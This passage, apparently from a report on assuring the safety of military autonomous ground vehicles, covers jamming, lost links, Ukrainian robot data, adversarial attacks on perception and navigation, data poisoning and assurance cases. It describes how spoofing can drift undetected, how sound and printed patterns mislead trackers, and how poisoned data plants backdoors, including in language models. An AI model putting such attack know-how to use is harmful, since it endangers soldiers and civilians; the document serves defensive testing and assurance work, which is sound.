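of the time, or once in a million. But if smoke blinds all three 1 time in 1,000, they fail together about once in 1,000. Each sensor still fails only 1 time in 100, so separate tests of the three would not reveal the difference. Engineers call the smoke a common cause.

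| Design | Chance that all sensors fail together |
|---|---|
| Three sensors with independent failures | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Three sensors that smoke can blind together | About 1 in 1,000 |
| The same, plus a fourth that smoke also blinds | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Two of the three, plus a radar that works in smoke | About 1 in 90,000 |

The last row assumes that the radar fails 1 time in 100 for reasons unrelated to smoke. Replacing one sensor with a different kind is far better than adding another of the same kind, but the combined failure rate is still eleven times the rate calculated by simple multiplication.

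Mission tests may also miss a single cause of several failures. If smoke blinds all the sensors on 1 mission in 1,000, there is about a 74% chance that it won't happen in 299 test missions. Testers can find many of these weaknesses sooner by listing what each function depends on, then removing each shared item in turn, such as a power supply, a window, a map or a clock.

Many functions use satellite navigation, so its loss is a common cause of failure that is easy to overlook. The Department of the Interior's *GPS Interference Testing* (2026), a US government safety bulletin, warns that interference may deprive a drone of several functions at once, including autonomous navigation, obstacle avoidance, geofencing (which keeps a drone inside a set area) and automatic return after a lost link. Counting these as four separate protections in a safety argument would be wrong for any drone that needs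 a satellite position for all of them.

### An operator who may not be there

Radio links fail in ordinary use, which weakens the common safety argument that a person will take over if the software fails. Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia's army of robots* (2026) describes the Uran-9, a Russian combat robot, as controllable in towns from only 300 to 500 m away. Even within that range, the link often broke for between one minute and an hour and a half. The supply vehicle covers 180 m in one minute, and the longest break would outlast its whole 56-minute trip.

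Suppose the vehicle's software needs help on 1 mission in 20 and the radio link is down a tenth of the time. If these failures are independent, the operator can't give the help needed on 1 mission in 200. But a wooded valley can block radio and satellite signals together, and so can a jammer that covers both frequencies. If the software needs help mainly where the link is down, the figure approaches 1 in 20, and the operator adds almost no safety.

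The vehicle's plan for a lost radio link can also fail when satellite navigation is unavailable. An operator might have chosen "turn back" for one stretch of the route, but a vehicle that can't determine its position may be unable to find its way back. For each stretch, engineers have to check that the chosen action works without satellite navigation, or specify another that does.

Delay makes operator takeover less effective even when the radio link works. Suppose video takes half a second to arrive, the operator needs 1.5 seconds to react, and the vehicle needs its usual half second before the brakes take effect. At 3 metres per second, the supply vehicle stops in almost 10 m instead of about 4 m. At 10 metres per second on dry ground, it needs 37.5 m instead of 17.5 m. An operator who was watching another vehicle also has to work out what is happening. If that takes ten seconds, the supply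 vehicle travels another 30 m at 3 metres per second. Takeover is therefore useful mainly for a vehicle that has already stopped and needs advice, and the software has to handle emergencies itself.

Bidochko (2026) writes in *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* that each additional drone in Ukraine still generally requires another operator, and that large fleets will need software that lets one person supervise several. Evidence from vehicles that each had an operator's full attention would not apply to such a fleet, because a vehicle might have to wait for help. If a jammer stops ten vehicles supervised by one operator and each needs two minutes of help, the last one waits 18 minutes.

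An operator can avoid jamming by controlling a ground robot through a fibre-optic cable, but RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) explains that the cable limits the robot's range and that blasts, shrapnel or rough terrain can cut it. The alternative is for the vehicle to drive itself. An army therefore wants autonomy most where no operator can correct it, so the safety case for the autonomy software there cannot depend mainly on an operator taking over.

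### Ground robots in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has produced far more experience of these conditions than any test programme. According to Bidochko, Ukrainian ground robots had carried out more than 100,000 frontline missions by 20 August 2026. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence recorded more than 7,500 missions in January and over 14,000 in May (UNITED24 Media, *Ukraine’s Robot Army Has Already Completed 50,000 Battlefield Missions This Year*, 2026). Much of this work resembles the supply vehicle's. In one brigade, about 19 of every 20 robot tasks are deliveries or evacuations.

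Longer routes have made radio links harder to maintain. According to Bidochko, many early robots had a control range of 2 to 5 km, while supply and evacuation routes through the most dangerous zone now run for 15 to 20 km or more. Crews switch between radio, fibre-optic cable, relays on aircraft and Starlink, a satellite internet service. A broken video link can leave a robot stuck in a crater or on an exposed road. Since mid-2026 Russia has used dedicated jammers against the frequencies Starlink terminals use. The jammers mainly target drones flying far behind the front, but they also affect ground robots that use Starlink. Even without jamming, Starlink often cannot carry continuous video from a combat robot.

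Long missions also give a link more time to fail. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, quotes a soldier whose unit used one Termit robot for 18 sorties in a month, during which it spent 88.5 hours on the move. That is an average of almost five hours per sortie. If a link broke at random once every ten hours on average, a five-hour sortie would have about a 61% chance of finishing without a break, compared with 91% for the supply vehicle's trip.

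Missions often succeed despite such trouble, either because the robot keeps going or because the unit sends another. Near Pokrovsk in March 2026, a Bizon robot took 12 hours to collect a wounded soldier about 12 km away and bring him back. A small attack drone hit the robot and it briefly lost communications, but the soldier survived. In another case, the enemy destroyed six robots on their way to a trapped soldier before a seventh brought him out. Bidochko argues that losing the six robots was reasonable because the alternative was to send rescue teams over the same ground. Replacements have also become easier to get. The Modern War Institute at West Point reports that Ukrainian industry delivered 15,000 ground robots to frontline units in 2025, up from 2,000 the year before.

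Published figures on failure are much thinner:

| Figure | Who supplied it | Missing information |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 ground robots lost per day in one brigade | Chief executive of Tencore, a robot maker, in late 2025 | How many missions the brigade ran |
| Robots fail to arrive 4 times in 5 "in some conditions" | One Ukrainian officer | Which conditions, and how many attempts |
| At most 1% of systems used in combat are truly autonomous | Chief executive of Ark Robotics | How he counted them |

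Tencore's brigade lost a robot on 4% to 10% of its missions if it ran 50 a day, or on 20% to 50% if it ran ten. The officer blamed Russian drones and rough terrain for the failed deliveries, and none of these figures separates losses caused by jamming from the rest. Ukraine has systems that could collect such data. One plans and tracks robot missions, and another verifies completed sorties and awards units points for them. But calculating a failure rate would also require records of the sorties that were not completed.

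If the 1% estimate also applied to missions, only about 1,000 of the 100,000 would have involved a truly autonomous robot. The Center for Strategic and International Studies paper *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* similarly describes AI as improving particular functions, such as navigation over the last stretch to a goal, without making whole systems autonomous. The Ukrainian record is therefore strong evidence that radio links fail and that terrain stops vehicles, but weak evidence about how well software drives after the link is lost.

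### Why armies cannot simply jam a test range

A test team can reproduce mud and smoke on a training area, but radio interference continues past the fence. An air-ambulance crash in New Mexico on 14 May 2026 shows what can be nearby. A Beechcraft C90 with two pilots and two nurses aboard was flying to Ruidoso to collect a patient during a US military jamming exercise, and all four died. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*, which the US National Transportation Safety Board released in June, gives this sequence:

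| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 23:58 | Records of the aircraft's broadcast position drop from one every 2–3 seconds to about one a minute |
| 00:00 | The crew report that they have lost GPS and ask for a heading |
| 00:01 | The controller asks a supervisor to get the military to stop jamming |
| About 00:05 | The supervisor contacts the military |
| 00:07 | The position records return to their normal rate |
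| 00:08 | The crew report that they can see Ruidoso, and the controller clears them for a visual approach |
| About 00:10 | The supervisor tells the military that it can resume, and the position records slow again |
| 00:15 | The aircraft hits a mountainside at about 9,950 feet |

The night was clear but moonless, and the mountains lay between the aircraft and the airport. The preliminary report does not give a cause, and on 5 August the NTSB said it had not yet determined the probable cause or any contributing factors (Stars and Stripes, 2026). A final report is due in 2027. In WTOP News' *Military jamming disrupted a medical plane’s GPS system before it crashed* (2026), a retired airline pilot says that losing GPS should not by itself cause a crash, and that there must be more to the accident. The UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *NTSB Investigates GPS Jamming in New Mexico Plane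 Crash* (2026) describes the preliminary report as the first in which the NTSB has identified jamming as a factor, but the NTSB's own text does not go that far.

Whatever the cause, the timeline shows how hard it is to protect other users during a test. More than three minutes passed between the controller's request and the supervisor's contact with the military, and about seven between the crew's report and the return of normal position records. Three other aircraft also reported losing GPS. The interference affected both the crew's navigation and the position broadcasts that help others follow an aircraft, making it another common cause of failure. A separate satellite tracker aboard kept recording positions throughout the flight, so two receivers on one vehicle can respond differently to the same jamming.

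Jamming tests can disrupt GPS over a large area. A Federal Aviation Administration notice warned pilots that GPS might be unavailable within 240 nautical miles (about 440 km) at 10,000 feet, an area larger than France. The radius was 210 nautical miles just above the ground and 366 at 40,000 feet, because hills and the curve of the Earth block less of the jamming at higher altitudes. Tests of other kinds of interference may also require jamming. The Austin laboratory reports that the Army placed powerful jammers around the New Mexico range to keep false test signals from misleading civilian aircraft.

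Such limits leave little time to run test missions. The warning covered about three and a half hours on each of two nights, enough for the supply vehicle to make three complete trips per night. At that rate, 299 missions would take 100 nights. Ten vehicles could finish in ten nights, but they would all face the same jammer in the same weather, so their results would not be independent. An air traffic controller can also ask the military to stop jamming at any moment, as happened here.

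Testers can disrupt satellite navigation without broadcasting jamming signals outdoors. They can switch off the receiver, put the vehicle in a shielded chamber, or feed artificial signals into the receiver by cable. Switching off the receiver tests a sudden, complete loss of signal. Near the edge of a jammer's range, however, position fixes may become noisy, vanish for a few seconds and return, and the software has to decide each time whether to use them. Engineers could reproduce these conditions without transmitting anything by recording raw radio signals in a jammed area and replaying them by cable. But each recording matches only the route on which it was made. If the test vehicle turns where the recording vehicle went straight, the replayed satellite signals will correspond to positions on the original route instead of the vehicle's actual position.

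## Operating against an opponent who wants the vehicle to fail

Adversarial conditions are those that an opponent chooses in order to make the vehicle fail. Testers who replay recorded jamming decide where and when the vehicle loses its signal, but an opponent in war will look for the place and time at which the vehicle performs worst. A vehicle can therefore have an excellent record in mud, smoke and jamming and still be easy for an opponent to defeat.

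### An average and a maximum

Suppose the supply vehicle meets one of 1,000 equally common situations on each mission. It always fails in one of them and never in the other 999. Testers who send it on random missions will estimate a failure rate of about 0.1%. An opponent who can create the bad situation on every mission raises the rate to 100%.

Random testing estimates an average. If P(s) is how often situation s comes up and f(s) is the chance that the vehicle fails in it, then

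average failure rate = sum over all s of P(s) × f(s)

Against an opponent, the figure that matters is

worst-case failure rate = largest f(s) among the situations the opponent can produce

More test missions make the average more precise but bring it no closer to the maximum. The maximum also depends on what the opponent can do. If the bad situation is a flooded valley, the opponent probably cannot create it but may be able to wait for it.

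The two figures can rank vehicles in opposite orders:

| Version | Behaviour | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Always fails in one situation out of 1,000 | 0.1% | 100% |
| B | Fails 1 time in 100 in every situation | 1% | 1% |

Version A is ten times better than version B when situations arise by chance, but 100 times worse when an opponent can create any situation. An army that chooses between them by testing on random missions will buy version A. If it then sends out ten copies, the chance that all ten fail by accident is negligible, but a trick that stops one will stop them all because they run the same software.

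Learned components are a likely place for such weaknesses. The Department of Defense warns that small but clever changes to their inputs can easily deceive them, and that there may be no person watching to notice an absurd result. It expects most of its autonomous systems to have weaknesses that come from networks or AI. It also lists the risk that a system will seem effective in early, tightly controlled tests of its parts but prove ineffective in realistic conditions. It adds that there are few proven ways to test how well a system diagnoses and limits such problems itself.

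### False navigation signals

A jammed receiver reports no position, so the software can switch to another method, but a spoofed receiver reports a false position as though it were correct. For example, a vehicle might follow a track by satellite position alone, with a ditch 3 m from the centre line on each side. If an opponent shifts the reported position 3 m to the left, the controller steers right until the reported position is back on the centre line. This puts the vehicle in the right-hand ditch even though all its software has worked correctly.

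The innovation test catches a sudden jump but may accept a slow drift. Engineers can add a check that compares movement over a longer distance with an estimate made without satellite data. If that estimate is accurate to 1%, a disagreement of more than 10 m over the last kilometre means something is wrong. An opponent who wants to stay hidden can then shift the position by only about 10 m per kilometre, or 100 m over the supply vehicle's whole trip. That keeps the vehicle within about one map cell of where it should be, but the hidden error passes 3 m after 300 m of driving, so the vehicle needs a camera or lidar that measures the track itself to stay out of the ditch. On wet clay, if the vehicle's tracks slip by 5%, the opponent can shift the position by 50 m per kilometre without being detected.

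*ARMOR* (2025) describes a defence for drones whose controllers are trained by reinforcement learning. Under false GPS signals, a drone with an ordinary learned controller strayed far from its path and crashed, while one with the protected controller stayed close to its path and completed the mission. Across five kinds of physical attack, drones with the protected controller completed 88% of missions on average, never crashed, and drifted little even in the missions they failed.

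The absence of crashes is a more useful result than the 88% mission success rate, which is an average across five kinds of attack. The average would be the same if four of the attacks never worked and the fifth stopped 60% of missions, and an opponent would use the fifth. An officer would need to know the lowest of the five success rates and have some reason to think that a sixth kind of attack would not produce a lower one.

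### Patterns, lights and sounds that mislead perception

The best recent evidence from real aircraft concerns drones that use a camera to follow a person or an object. *Banshee* (2026) tests attacks that use sound to disturb the camera's stabilised mount, so that the tracking software loses its object or starts to follow another. In physical experiments across three settings of increasing difficulty, from a test bench to flight, attempts to switch the tracked object succeeded 79.1% of the time on average, and attempts to disable tracking succeeded 95.5% of the time. In flight, against an industrial drone whose built-in tracking software the researchers could not inspect, attempts to switch the object succeeded 60% of the time.

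The researchers attribute the lower success rate in flight to noise, which made the sound harder to control outdoors, rather than to any resistance in the drone. If they are right, an opponent with better equipment would succeed more often.

*FlyTrap* (2025) tests an object that makes a drone misjudge its distance from the person it is following and fly too close. The researchers tried it on three consumer drones, again without access to the software, in ten flights each from fixed starting distances. The ranges in the last column are 95% confidence intervals from ten flights.

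| Drone | Result of the attack | Success rate | Range consistent with ten flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | Caught with a net | 60% | 26% to 88% |
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | Close enough for an attack on its sensors | 30% | 7% to 65% |
| DJI Neo | Crashed | 60% | 26% to 88% |
| HoverAir | Crashed | 80% | 44% to 97% |

Ten flights are far too few to establish a rate, but one success is enough to prove the weakness exists. The Department of Defense points out that proving something exists is far easier than proving it does not, and that safety means proving hazards do not exist. A defender would therefore need much more evidence to rule out the weakness than an attacker would need to demonstrate it.

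Neither experiment involved choosing a route. The results would apply most directly to the supply vehicle if it drove in a convoy and used a camera to follow the truck ahead. It might then get closer until it hit the truck, or turn off to follow a different vehicle.

An opponent can also attack obstacle detection and mapping. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026), which covers small drones, reports that printed patterns designed to work at different heights, angles and light levels mislead vision software more than 80% of the time. It also lists projected spotlights, infrared lasers and deliberately cast shadows as methods of attack.

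The defences in the survey help only partly. Comparing the camera with lidar, depth or inertial readings exposes a printed pattern, but researchers have built solid objects that mislead all these sensors at once. Another method treats a suspicious patch as an obstruction and removes it from the image, which lowers attack success by about 30%. If 80% of attacks succeeded before, 56% would still succeed if that reduction is relative, or 50% if it is in percentage points. According to the survey, researchers also lack a standard set of physical attacks for small drones and mostly test on ordinary image collections, which makes defences hard to compare.

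There is less evidence about navigation itself. *Safety of Embodied Navigation* (2025), a survey of robots and software agents that move through their surroundings, describes research on attacking them as relatively limited. Early attacks often failed in realistic settings because a moving robot's camera captures the attacker's pattern from many angles and against cluttered backgrounds. Researchers later designed attacks specifically for navigation. Published attacks on route planning may therefore be scarce because few people have tried them.

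### Obstacles and decoys for a cautious planner

An opponent can make the vehicle fail by delaying it, without causing a collision. If each dummy laid across the track holds the supply vehicle up for five minutes, 12 dummies add an hour and more than double the 56-minute trip, even though the vehicle never breaks a safety rule.

Caution also makes a route easier to manipulate. In the meadow, the straight route costs 3 plus the cost of cell B3, and the detour costs 9, so the search chooses the detour once it puts B3 above 6. Grass costs 1 and bog costs 50. If p is the network's estimate of the chance of bog, the planner detours when

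- using the average cost: 1 + 49p > 6, or p above about 10%
- using the average over the worst tenth: 1 + 490p > 6, or p above about 1%

Suppose an opponent has laid an ambush in row A. To send the vehicle there, they have to make the ground in B3 look doubtful. The cautious planner is better at avoiding real bogs, but it is easier to divert because the opponent needs to raise the network's estimate only a tenth as much as with the other planner. Trials would be needed to show how much effort it takes to shift a real network's estimates by that amount.

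Runtime monitors create a similar opening, because an opponent who can trigger the alarm can also trigger the vehicle's response. If the vehicle stops when its cameras are obscured, an opponent with smoke grenades can choose where it stops. Engineers who add a fallback controller should therefore ask what happens if an opponent triggers it on purpose at the worst point on the route.

Designers can make the vehicle less predictable. If three routes have similar costs and the planner picks one at random, a single ambush catches one trip in three instead of every trip, but testers then need evidence for all three routes. Designers can also make the vehicle stop less readily, but this is more dangerous. A vehicle that drives on after waiting 30 seconds will get past a dummy in its path, but it will also drive over a wounded soldier who cannot move.

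### Corrupted maps, training data and software

Before the vehicle sets out, an opponent can also change what it relies on. If they change the cost of the bog in B3 from 50 to 1, the vehicle will sink there just as it would after an accidental mapping error. A digital signature, a code that reveals any later change to a file, protects the map between the office and the vehicle, but it does not show that the map was right when somebody signed it. The Warthog's route planner learned partly from public map data, and anyone can edit some public maps.

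Corrupting the training data is called data poisoning. It can plant a backdoor, which makes the trained network behave normally until it encounters a trigger the attacker chose, such as a particular sign beside the road. If the test missions never include the trigger, they will not reveal the backdoor, no matter how many the testers run.

Adding more clean training data may not dilute poisoned data. ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* describes a study by the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and Anthropic in which 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in language models of any size, making them produce gibberish when a trigger word appeared. The study concerned text, so it does not establish how many poisoned images or recorded drives it would take to plant a backdoor in a terrain network. It is still a reason not to assume that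 a large training set is safe just because an opponent could tamper with only a tiny fraction of it.

Most defences involve keeping records and controlling access. Developers can log the source of each recorded drive, sign every software update, and keep the code that can move the vehicle separate from the rest. The Department of Defense lists training data, sensors, data links and updates as the sources of information that an opponent could degrade or falsify. It considers the problem worse when a network is trained only on limited or synthetic data, or when a design has few backups.

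### What a robustness certificate guarantees

Some of the proof tools for neural networks can issue a robustness certificate. It guarantees that the network's decision about one particular picture stays the same for every picture within a small numerical distance of it. Usually the distance is the largest change to any single pixel:

if |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i, then decision(x′) = decision(x)

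Here x is the original picture, x′ is the changed one and ε is the size of change that the certificate covers. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 255, and the network scores a patch of ground 30 points higher as "passable" than as "blocked". The tool proves that changing every pixel by up to one level can narrow this gap by at most 12 points, with the limit rising in proportion for larger changes. A change of two levels leaves a gap of at least 6 points, so the decision cannot change, but a change of three levels might reverse it. The certificate therefore covers ε = 2, and it holds within that limit however the opponent chooses the changes.

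Physical changes are much larger than that:

| Change in the scene | Effect on an affected pixel |
|---|---|
| Shadow that halves the light on pale gravel | 200 → 100 |
| White sticker on a dark surface | 40 → 240 |
| Vehicle tilts, so that the edge of a white post moves by one pixel | 60 → 220 |

In the last row, nothing in front of the vehicle has changed, and a person would call the two pictures the same. But one pixel has changed by 80 times the certificate's limit, so the pictures are far apart by the certificate's measure.

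A certificate also guarantees only that small changes will not alter the network's decision, not that the decision is right. If the network mistakes a bog for grass, the certificate confirms that it will keep doing so under those changes.

Other certificates cover changes closer to what an opponent can do, such as any pattern within a small square of the picture. Suppose the supply vehicle's camera has a 90-degree field of view, so that the picture is 8 m wide at the vehicle's stopping distance of 4 m. A certificate for squares up to a tenth of the picture's width would cover any printed board up to 80 cm across, since the board would look smaller from farther away. The engineers could then claim that no single board up to that size will change the network's decision before it is too late to stop. The claim would not cover two boards or a larger object such as a tarpaulin.

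### Adversarial testing and SABER

Where no certificate applies, testers can play the opponent. The Department of Defense describes adversarial testing as using simulated enemy forces and hostile AI to find weaknesses and work out how each would harm the mission. Testers should repeat it as they learn more about the system, vary the method of attack, and check that each layer of defence works when an earlier one has failed. The department warns that the tests are expensive and wear out vehicles, and that the testers' assumptions about the enemy may be wrong.

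Search programs can do part of the work of testing against an opponent. *White paper* (2026), on transferring civilian research to military software, argues that validating a model only in normal conditions provides no evidence about how it behaves once an opponent is active. It proposes testing drone navigation with search tools that look for failures in a car's braking distance. It rates such tools at 5 to 6 on the usual nine-level scale of technical maturity, well short of proven use in service.

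The scoring would have to change too. Adaptive stress testing deducts points for unlikely disturbances, but a disturbance's rarity in nature does not make an opponent less likely to cause it. Testers looking for deliberate attacks should instead deduct points for disturbances that are expensive or difficult for the opponent to create.

The US military has started a programme, DARPA's *SABER*, to test attacks on AI in real vehicles. It aims to build a red team, a group that plays the attacker, for autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft that could enter service within one to three years. According to the programme's web page, researchers have usually tested such attacks under much more controlled conditions than a battlefield would allow, and nobody has demonstrated them in operational settings, so the security risks of battlefield AI "remain largely unknown".

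DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) discusses the off-road software from the RACER programme, which uses colour cameras and lidar, and a drone with colour and thermal cameras. The red team has to consider effects on several sensors. DARPA will also vary how much information it gives the team about the system under attack, which is valuable because it can show how much of the vehicle's safety depends on secrecy. A vehicle that resists attack only while its software stays secret may become easy to defeat once the enemy has captured a vehicle of that type.

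SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* describes a red-teaming programme planned to last about two years. After four months of preparation, teams carry out four exercises against ground vehicles over nine months. They then repeat the process with drones and write up the lessons. The programme manager, Nathaniel Bastian, told the magazine that earlier work had concentrated too much on the AI model. An opponent can also manipulate the surroundings, the sensors, the data links and the way the software calls the model.

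DARPA also quotes Bastian as saying that nobody has fully explored how an adversary could combine different attacks to do real harm. Smoke that is harmless alone, for example, may matter when it blocks the lidar's view of an object built to fool the camera. A red team that knows 20 attacks has 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three to consider.

DARPA does not appear to have published results from any of the exercises, and the latest news is about contracts. In February, Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported that BAE Systems had received $3.9 million. In May, Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests. If the four months of preparation began with Kitware's contract, the ground-vehicle exercises would run from September 2026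 to about June 2027.

### Whether anyone can show safety under attack in advance

There is a serious argument that no amount of this work can demonstrate safety, because testers do not know what the opponent can do. The Department of Defense notes that realistic data on how adversaries will behave in a future war are unavailable, and that adversaries hide their plans and mislead observers. Red teams can try only the attacks they think of. Suppose a red team makes 299 different attacks on the supply vehicle and all of them fail. The formula for missions without a failure would seem to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100. But the formula requires the tests to be a random sample of what will happen later, and they are not, because an opponent will look for an attack the red team did not try.

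The opponent also adapts when engineers repair a weakness, so past attacks become a worse guide to future ones. For example, if engineers filter suspicious patches out of images, an opponent who obtains the filter can look for patterns that get past it.

RAND's *Implications for strategic stability of attacks on military AI systems*, a study for the British government based on five scenarios, finds that it is hard to tell a deliberate attack from an ordinary malfunction. If an army records spoofing attacks as navigation faults, its engineers may spend months looking for a bug that does not exist. The study recommends a review after every significant incident.

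The Department of Defense says complete testing before deployment is often impossible, and recommends that red teams keep attacking autonomous systems after they enter service. This helps find weaknesses sooner, but the officer who sends out the first vehicles still has to decide without the results of those attacks.

One reply is that attacks cost something. The worst case applies only on missions where the opponent manages to create it. If that happens on a fraction q of missions, the vehicle in the opening example has a failure rate of

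q + (1 − q) × 0.001

An opponent who can set up the bad situation on one trip in 20 causes failures on about 5.1% of trips. If changes of route and timing reduce this to one trip in 200, the rate falls to about 0.6%. The opponent also has to find the bad situation, which takes about 500 attempts on average if they try the 1,000 situations in turn. Each attempt against a vehicle in the field may reveal the person making it.

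This reply is weaker when attacks take little effort. An opponent with a captured vehicle can make the 500 attempts away from the battlefield, and a printed pattern that works once may work on every vehicle with the same software. The drone experiments succeeded without any access to the software. RAND suggests that attacks on AI may shift the balance in favour of the attacker. Engineers therefore have to make the argument about effort separately for each kind of attack.

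A better reply is to claim safety only against an opponent with stated limits, because engineers can test or prove that, whereas nobody can test safety against every opponent. The proof about the track already has this form, since it holds for any measurement errors below 3 m, whether they arise by chance or an opponent causes them. The certificate for printed boards is another example. The officer can then check intelligence reports for whether this enemy can shift the measurement by 3 m or has been putting up boards wider than 80 cm. The opponent may still have a method that exceeds the limit, and an officer who reads only the conclusion may overlook that the claim has a limit.

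Some limits hold even when the software has been deceived. A mechanical governor that keeps the supply vehicle to 3 metres per second works even if an opponent controls the map, the camera picture and the satellite position. A collision at that speed releases about an eleventh of the energy of one at 10 metres per second, because energy grows with the square of speed. If a separate timer cuts the power after 75 minutes, the vehicle cannot get more than 13.5 km from the depot. A software boundary on a map gives no such guarantee, because it depends on the position that the opponent may be falsifying.

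These guarantees hold only if no message to the vehicle can change the governor or the timer, so operators cannot raise the speed by radio when the vehicle comes under fire. The limits also reduce the harm but do not rule it out. A tracked vehicle at 3 metres per second can still crush a person lying in the grass, and a timer that cuts the power may leave the ammunition on a bare ridge. On a fixed-wing aircraft, the same timer would cause a crash, so designers have to limit the area it can reach by loading less fuel, and accept that it may come down anywhere in that area.

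## Combining the evidence and deciding to field a system

A proof that the supply vehicle stays on its track, a record of 299 test missions and a governor that limits it to 3 metres per second support different claims. The officer deciding whether to use the vehicle needs to know what they show together and which questions they leave unanswered. Engineers explain this in an assurance case, a written argument that links a safety claim to its evidence and states its assumptions.

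### An assurance case for the supply vehicle

The argument starts from a claim narrow enough to check, such as "Within its operating envelope, the supply vehicle stops before it reaches any person standing in its path." Engineers then split the claim into sub-claims that would together make it true.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Detection: the software detects a standing person from at least 6 m away | 299 detections in 299 staged approaches to dummies | The dummies look like people to the lidar |
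| Reaction: the brakes take effect within half a second of detection | A proof about the stopping logic, and timing measurements on the vehicle's own computer | The vehicle runs the version that the engineers analysed |
| Braking: the vehicle slows by at least 2 m/s² | Brake tests with a full load on every surface in the envelope | No later trip carries a heavier load |

At 3 m/s, the vehicle needs 3.75 m to stop, so it halts 2.25 m short of a person it detects 6 m away.

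Reviewers should also question whether the sub-claims are enough to establish the main claim. For example, if someone walks out from behind a hedge 3 m ahead, the vehicle would hit that person even though all three sub-claims are true. The engineers then have to add a sub-claim about hedges or limit the main claim to people already visible at 6 m.

A new fact can defeat the case without another trial. Suppose a technician notices in photographs of the trials that the dummies wore vests with reflective strips, which return far more laser light than a camouflage uniform. The detection of all 299 dummies then no longer supports the claim that the vehicle will detect soldiers. The sub-claims about reaction and braking still hold, but the main claim is unsupported until testers repeat the trials with uniforms. If detection proves reliable only within 3 m, the vehicle must slow to about 2.3 metres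 per second to stop half a metre short of a soldier, and the 10 km trip takes 72 minutes instead of 56.

Because the engineers had written down the assumption about the dummies, the technician could tell which sub-claim the photograph affected. If they had reported only the 299 detections, the vests might have seemed unimportant.

An assurance case can also give false comfort, because its writers usually want the system to pass. A British Nimrod patrol aircraft had a safety case when it caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway and treated the work as paperwork. The safety case missed the danger that destroyed the aircraft. One defence is to pay a separate team to look for facts like the reflective vests.

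### Keeping the case current

Every software update requires checking which sub-claims still hold. Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025) automate part of this check in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*. Their example is a small ground robot that patrols four points in a nuclear store, slows down when radiation passes one threshold and halts at a higher one.

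Engineers describe the robot in a mathematical model and list the properties it must have, such as always stopping after a critical reading. When they save a change to the list, a program rechecks the model and rewrites the assurance case, giving each property its own sub-claim with a link to the result. Engineers therefore don't have to copy results by hand, which is slow and error-prone.

The researchers also propose tagging the sub-claims. One tag names an assumption that a runtime monitor should check, and if the monitor finds a violation, the sub-claim reopens. Another estimates the effort needed to renew the evidence. After an update, engineers could then immediately rerun the proofs that take little effort and reserve laborious human review for the sub-claims that need it.

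So far, Abeywickrama and colleagues have built only the part of the tool that works before deployment. They leave monitoring, updates in service and learned components to future work, and people still insert the tags by hand. The tool would therefore not yet help with retraining the supply vehicle's terrain network, which may well be the vehicle's most frequent change. It would not have caught the problem with the reflective vests either, because no property or proof result changed.

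People also still have to read the argument. In the verified model, the robot's emergency mode stops it where it is to await recovery, but in their discussion of regulation the researchers describe the same mode as an immediate withdrawal. A reader could wrongly expect the robot to leave the radioactive area, even though the proof that it stops is correct.

### A defence case with preliminary evidence

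*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026), a report on a research workshop held in June 2024, includes the French Army's CoHoMa challenge among its 11 case studies. In the challenge, operators in a vehicle work with robots in the field and must reach a series of lines without being detected. The evidence came from physical experiments and simulation, and the report classes it as "Preliminary scenario-based evidence".

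Three behaviours still lacked guarantees: stopping and warning the operator when navigation is impossible, backtracking when communications fail, and disabling a trap with a robot and a drone together. The supply vehicle would need the first two whenever an enemy jammed it. The challenge also does not specify which tasks the robots must perform autonomously. Without that information, engineers cannot write the main claim of an assurance case, because they do not know what the software is responsible for.

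A civilian project in the same report had got further with a drone that inspects mines, where there is no satellite navigation. The drone has to retrace its path and land safely if it loses its signal. The engineers listed the hazards, derived safety requirements from them and gathered evidence in a laboratory and a simulator. Farrell and colleagues still list the need for stronger evidence covering harsh underground conditions as an open problem, and the drone faces no opponent trying to make it fail.

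### Who accepts the remaining risk

Residual risk is the risk that remains after engineers have removed or reduced the hazards as far as they can. Under MIL-STD-882E, the US military's standard for system safety, a named official has to accept it before the system exposes people to the hazard. The standard rates each hazard by its severity and its probability. For a hazard that could kill someone, its example figures and the Pentagon's acquisition rules lead to this division:

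| Chance of a death over one vehicle's life | Risk level | Who can accept it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 or more | High | The service's acquisition executive |
| From 1 in 1,000 down to 1 in a million | Serious | The programme executive officer |
| Less than 1 in a million | Medium | The programme manager |

A representative of the users must formally agree before anyone accepts a high or serious risk.

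Suppose the supply vehicle has a one in a million chance of killing someone on each trip. Over 500 trips, the chance is about 1 in 2,000, which is a serious risk. Over 5,000 trips, it is about 1 in 200, which is a high risk, and a more senior official has to decide whether to accept it. Keeping the vehicles in service longer can therefore require a new decision, even if the software has not changed.

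The figure of one in a million is difficult to support, since showing it by testing alone would take about 3 million missions without a death. Because people can rarely estimate how often software will fail, the standard bases the amount of checking on how much control the software has and how much harm it could do. Software that controls a potentially lethal hazard without human intervention requires the most thorough checking, including analysis of its design and code. If developers skip any of that work, they have to report the software's contribution to risk as high.

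This rule is sensible for conventional programs but less useful for a neural network, because reading the code reveals little about what the network will mistake for grass. The probability scale also doesn't obviously account for an opponent, who can make a rare situation common.

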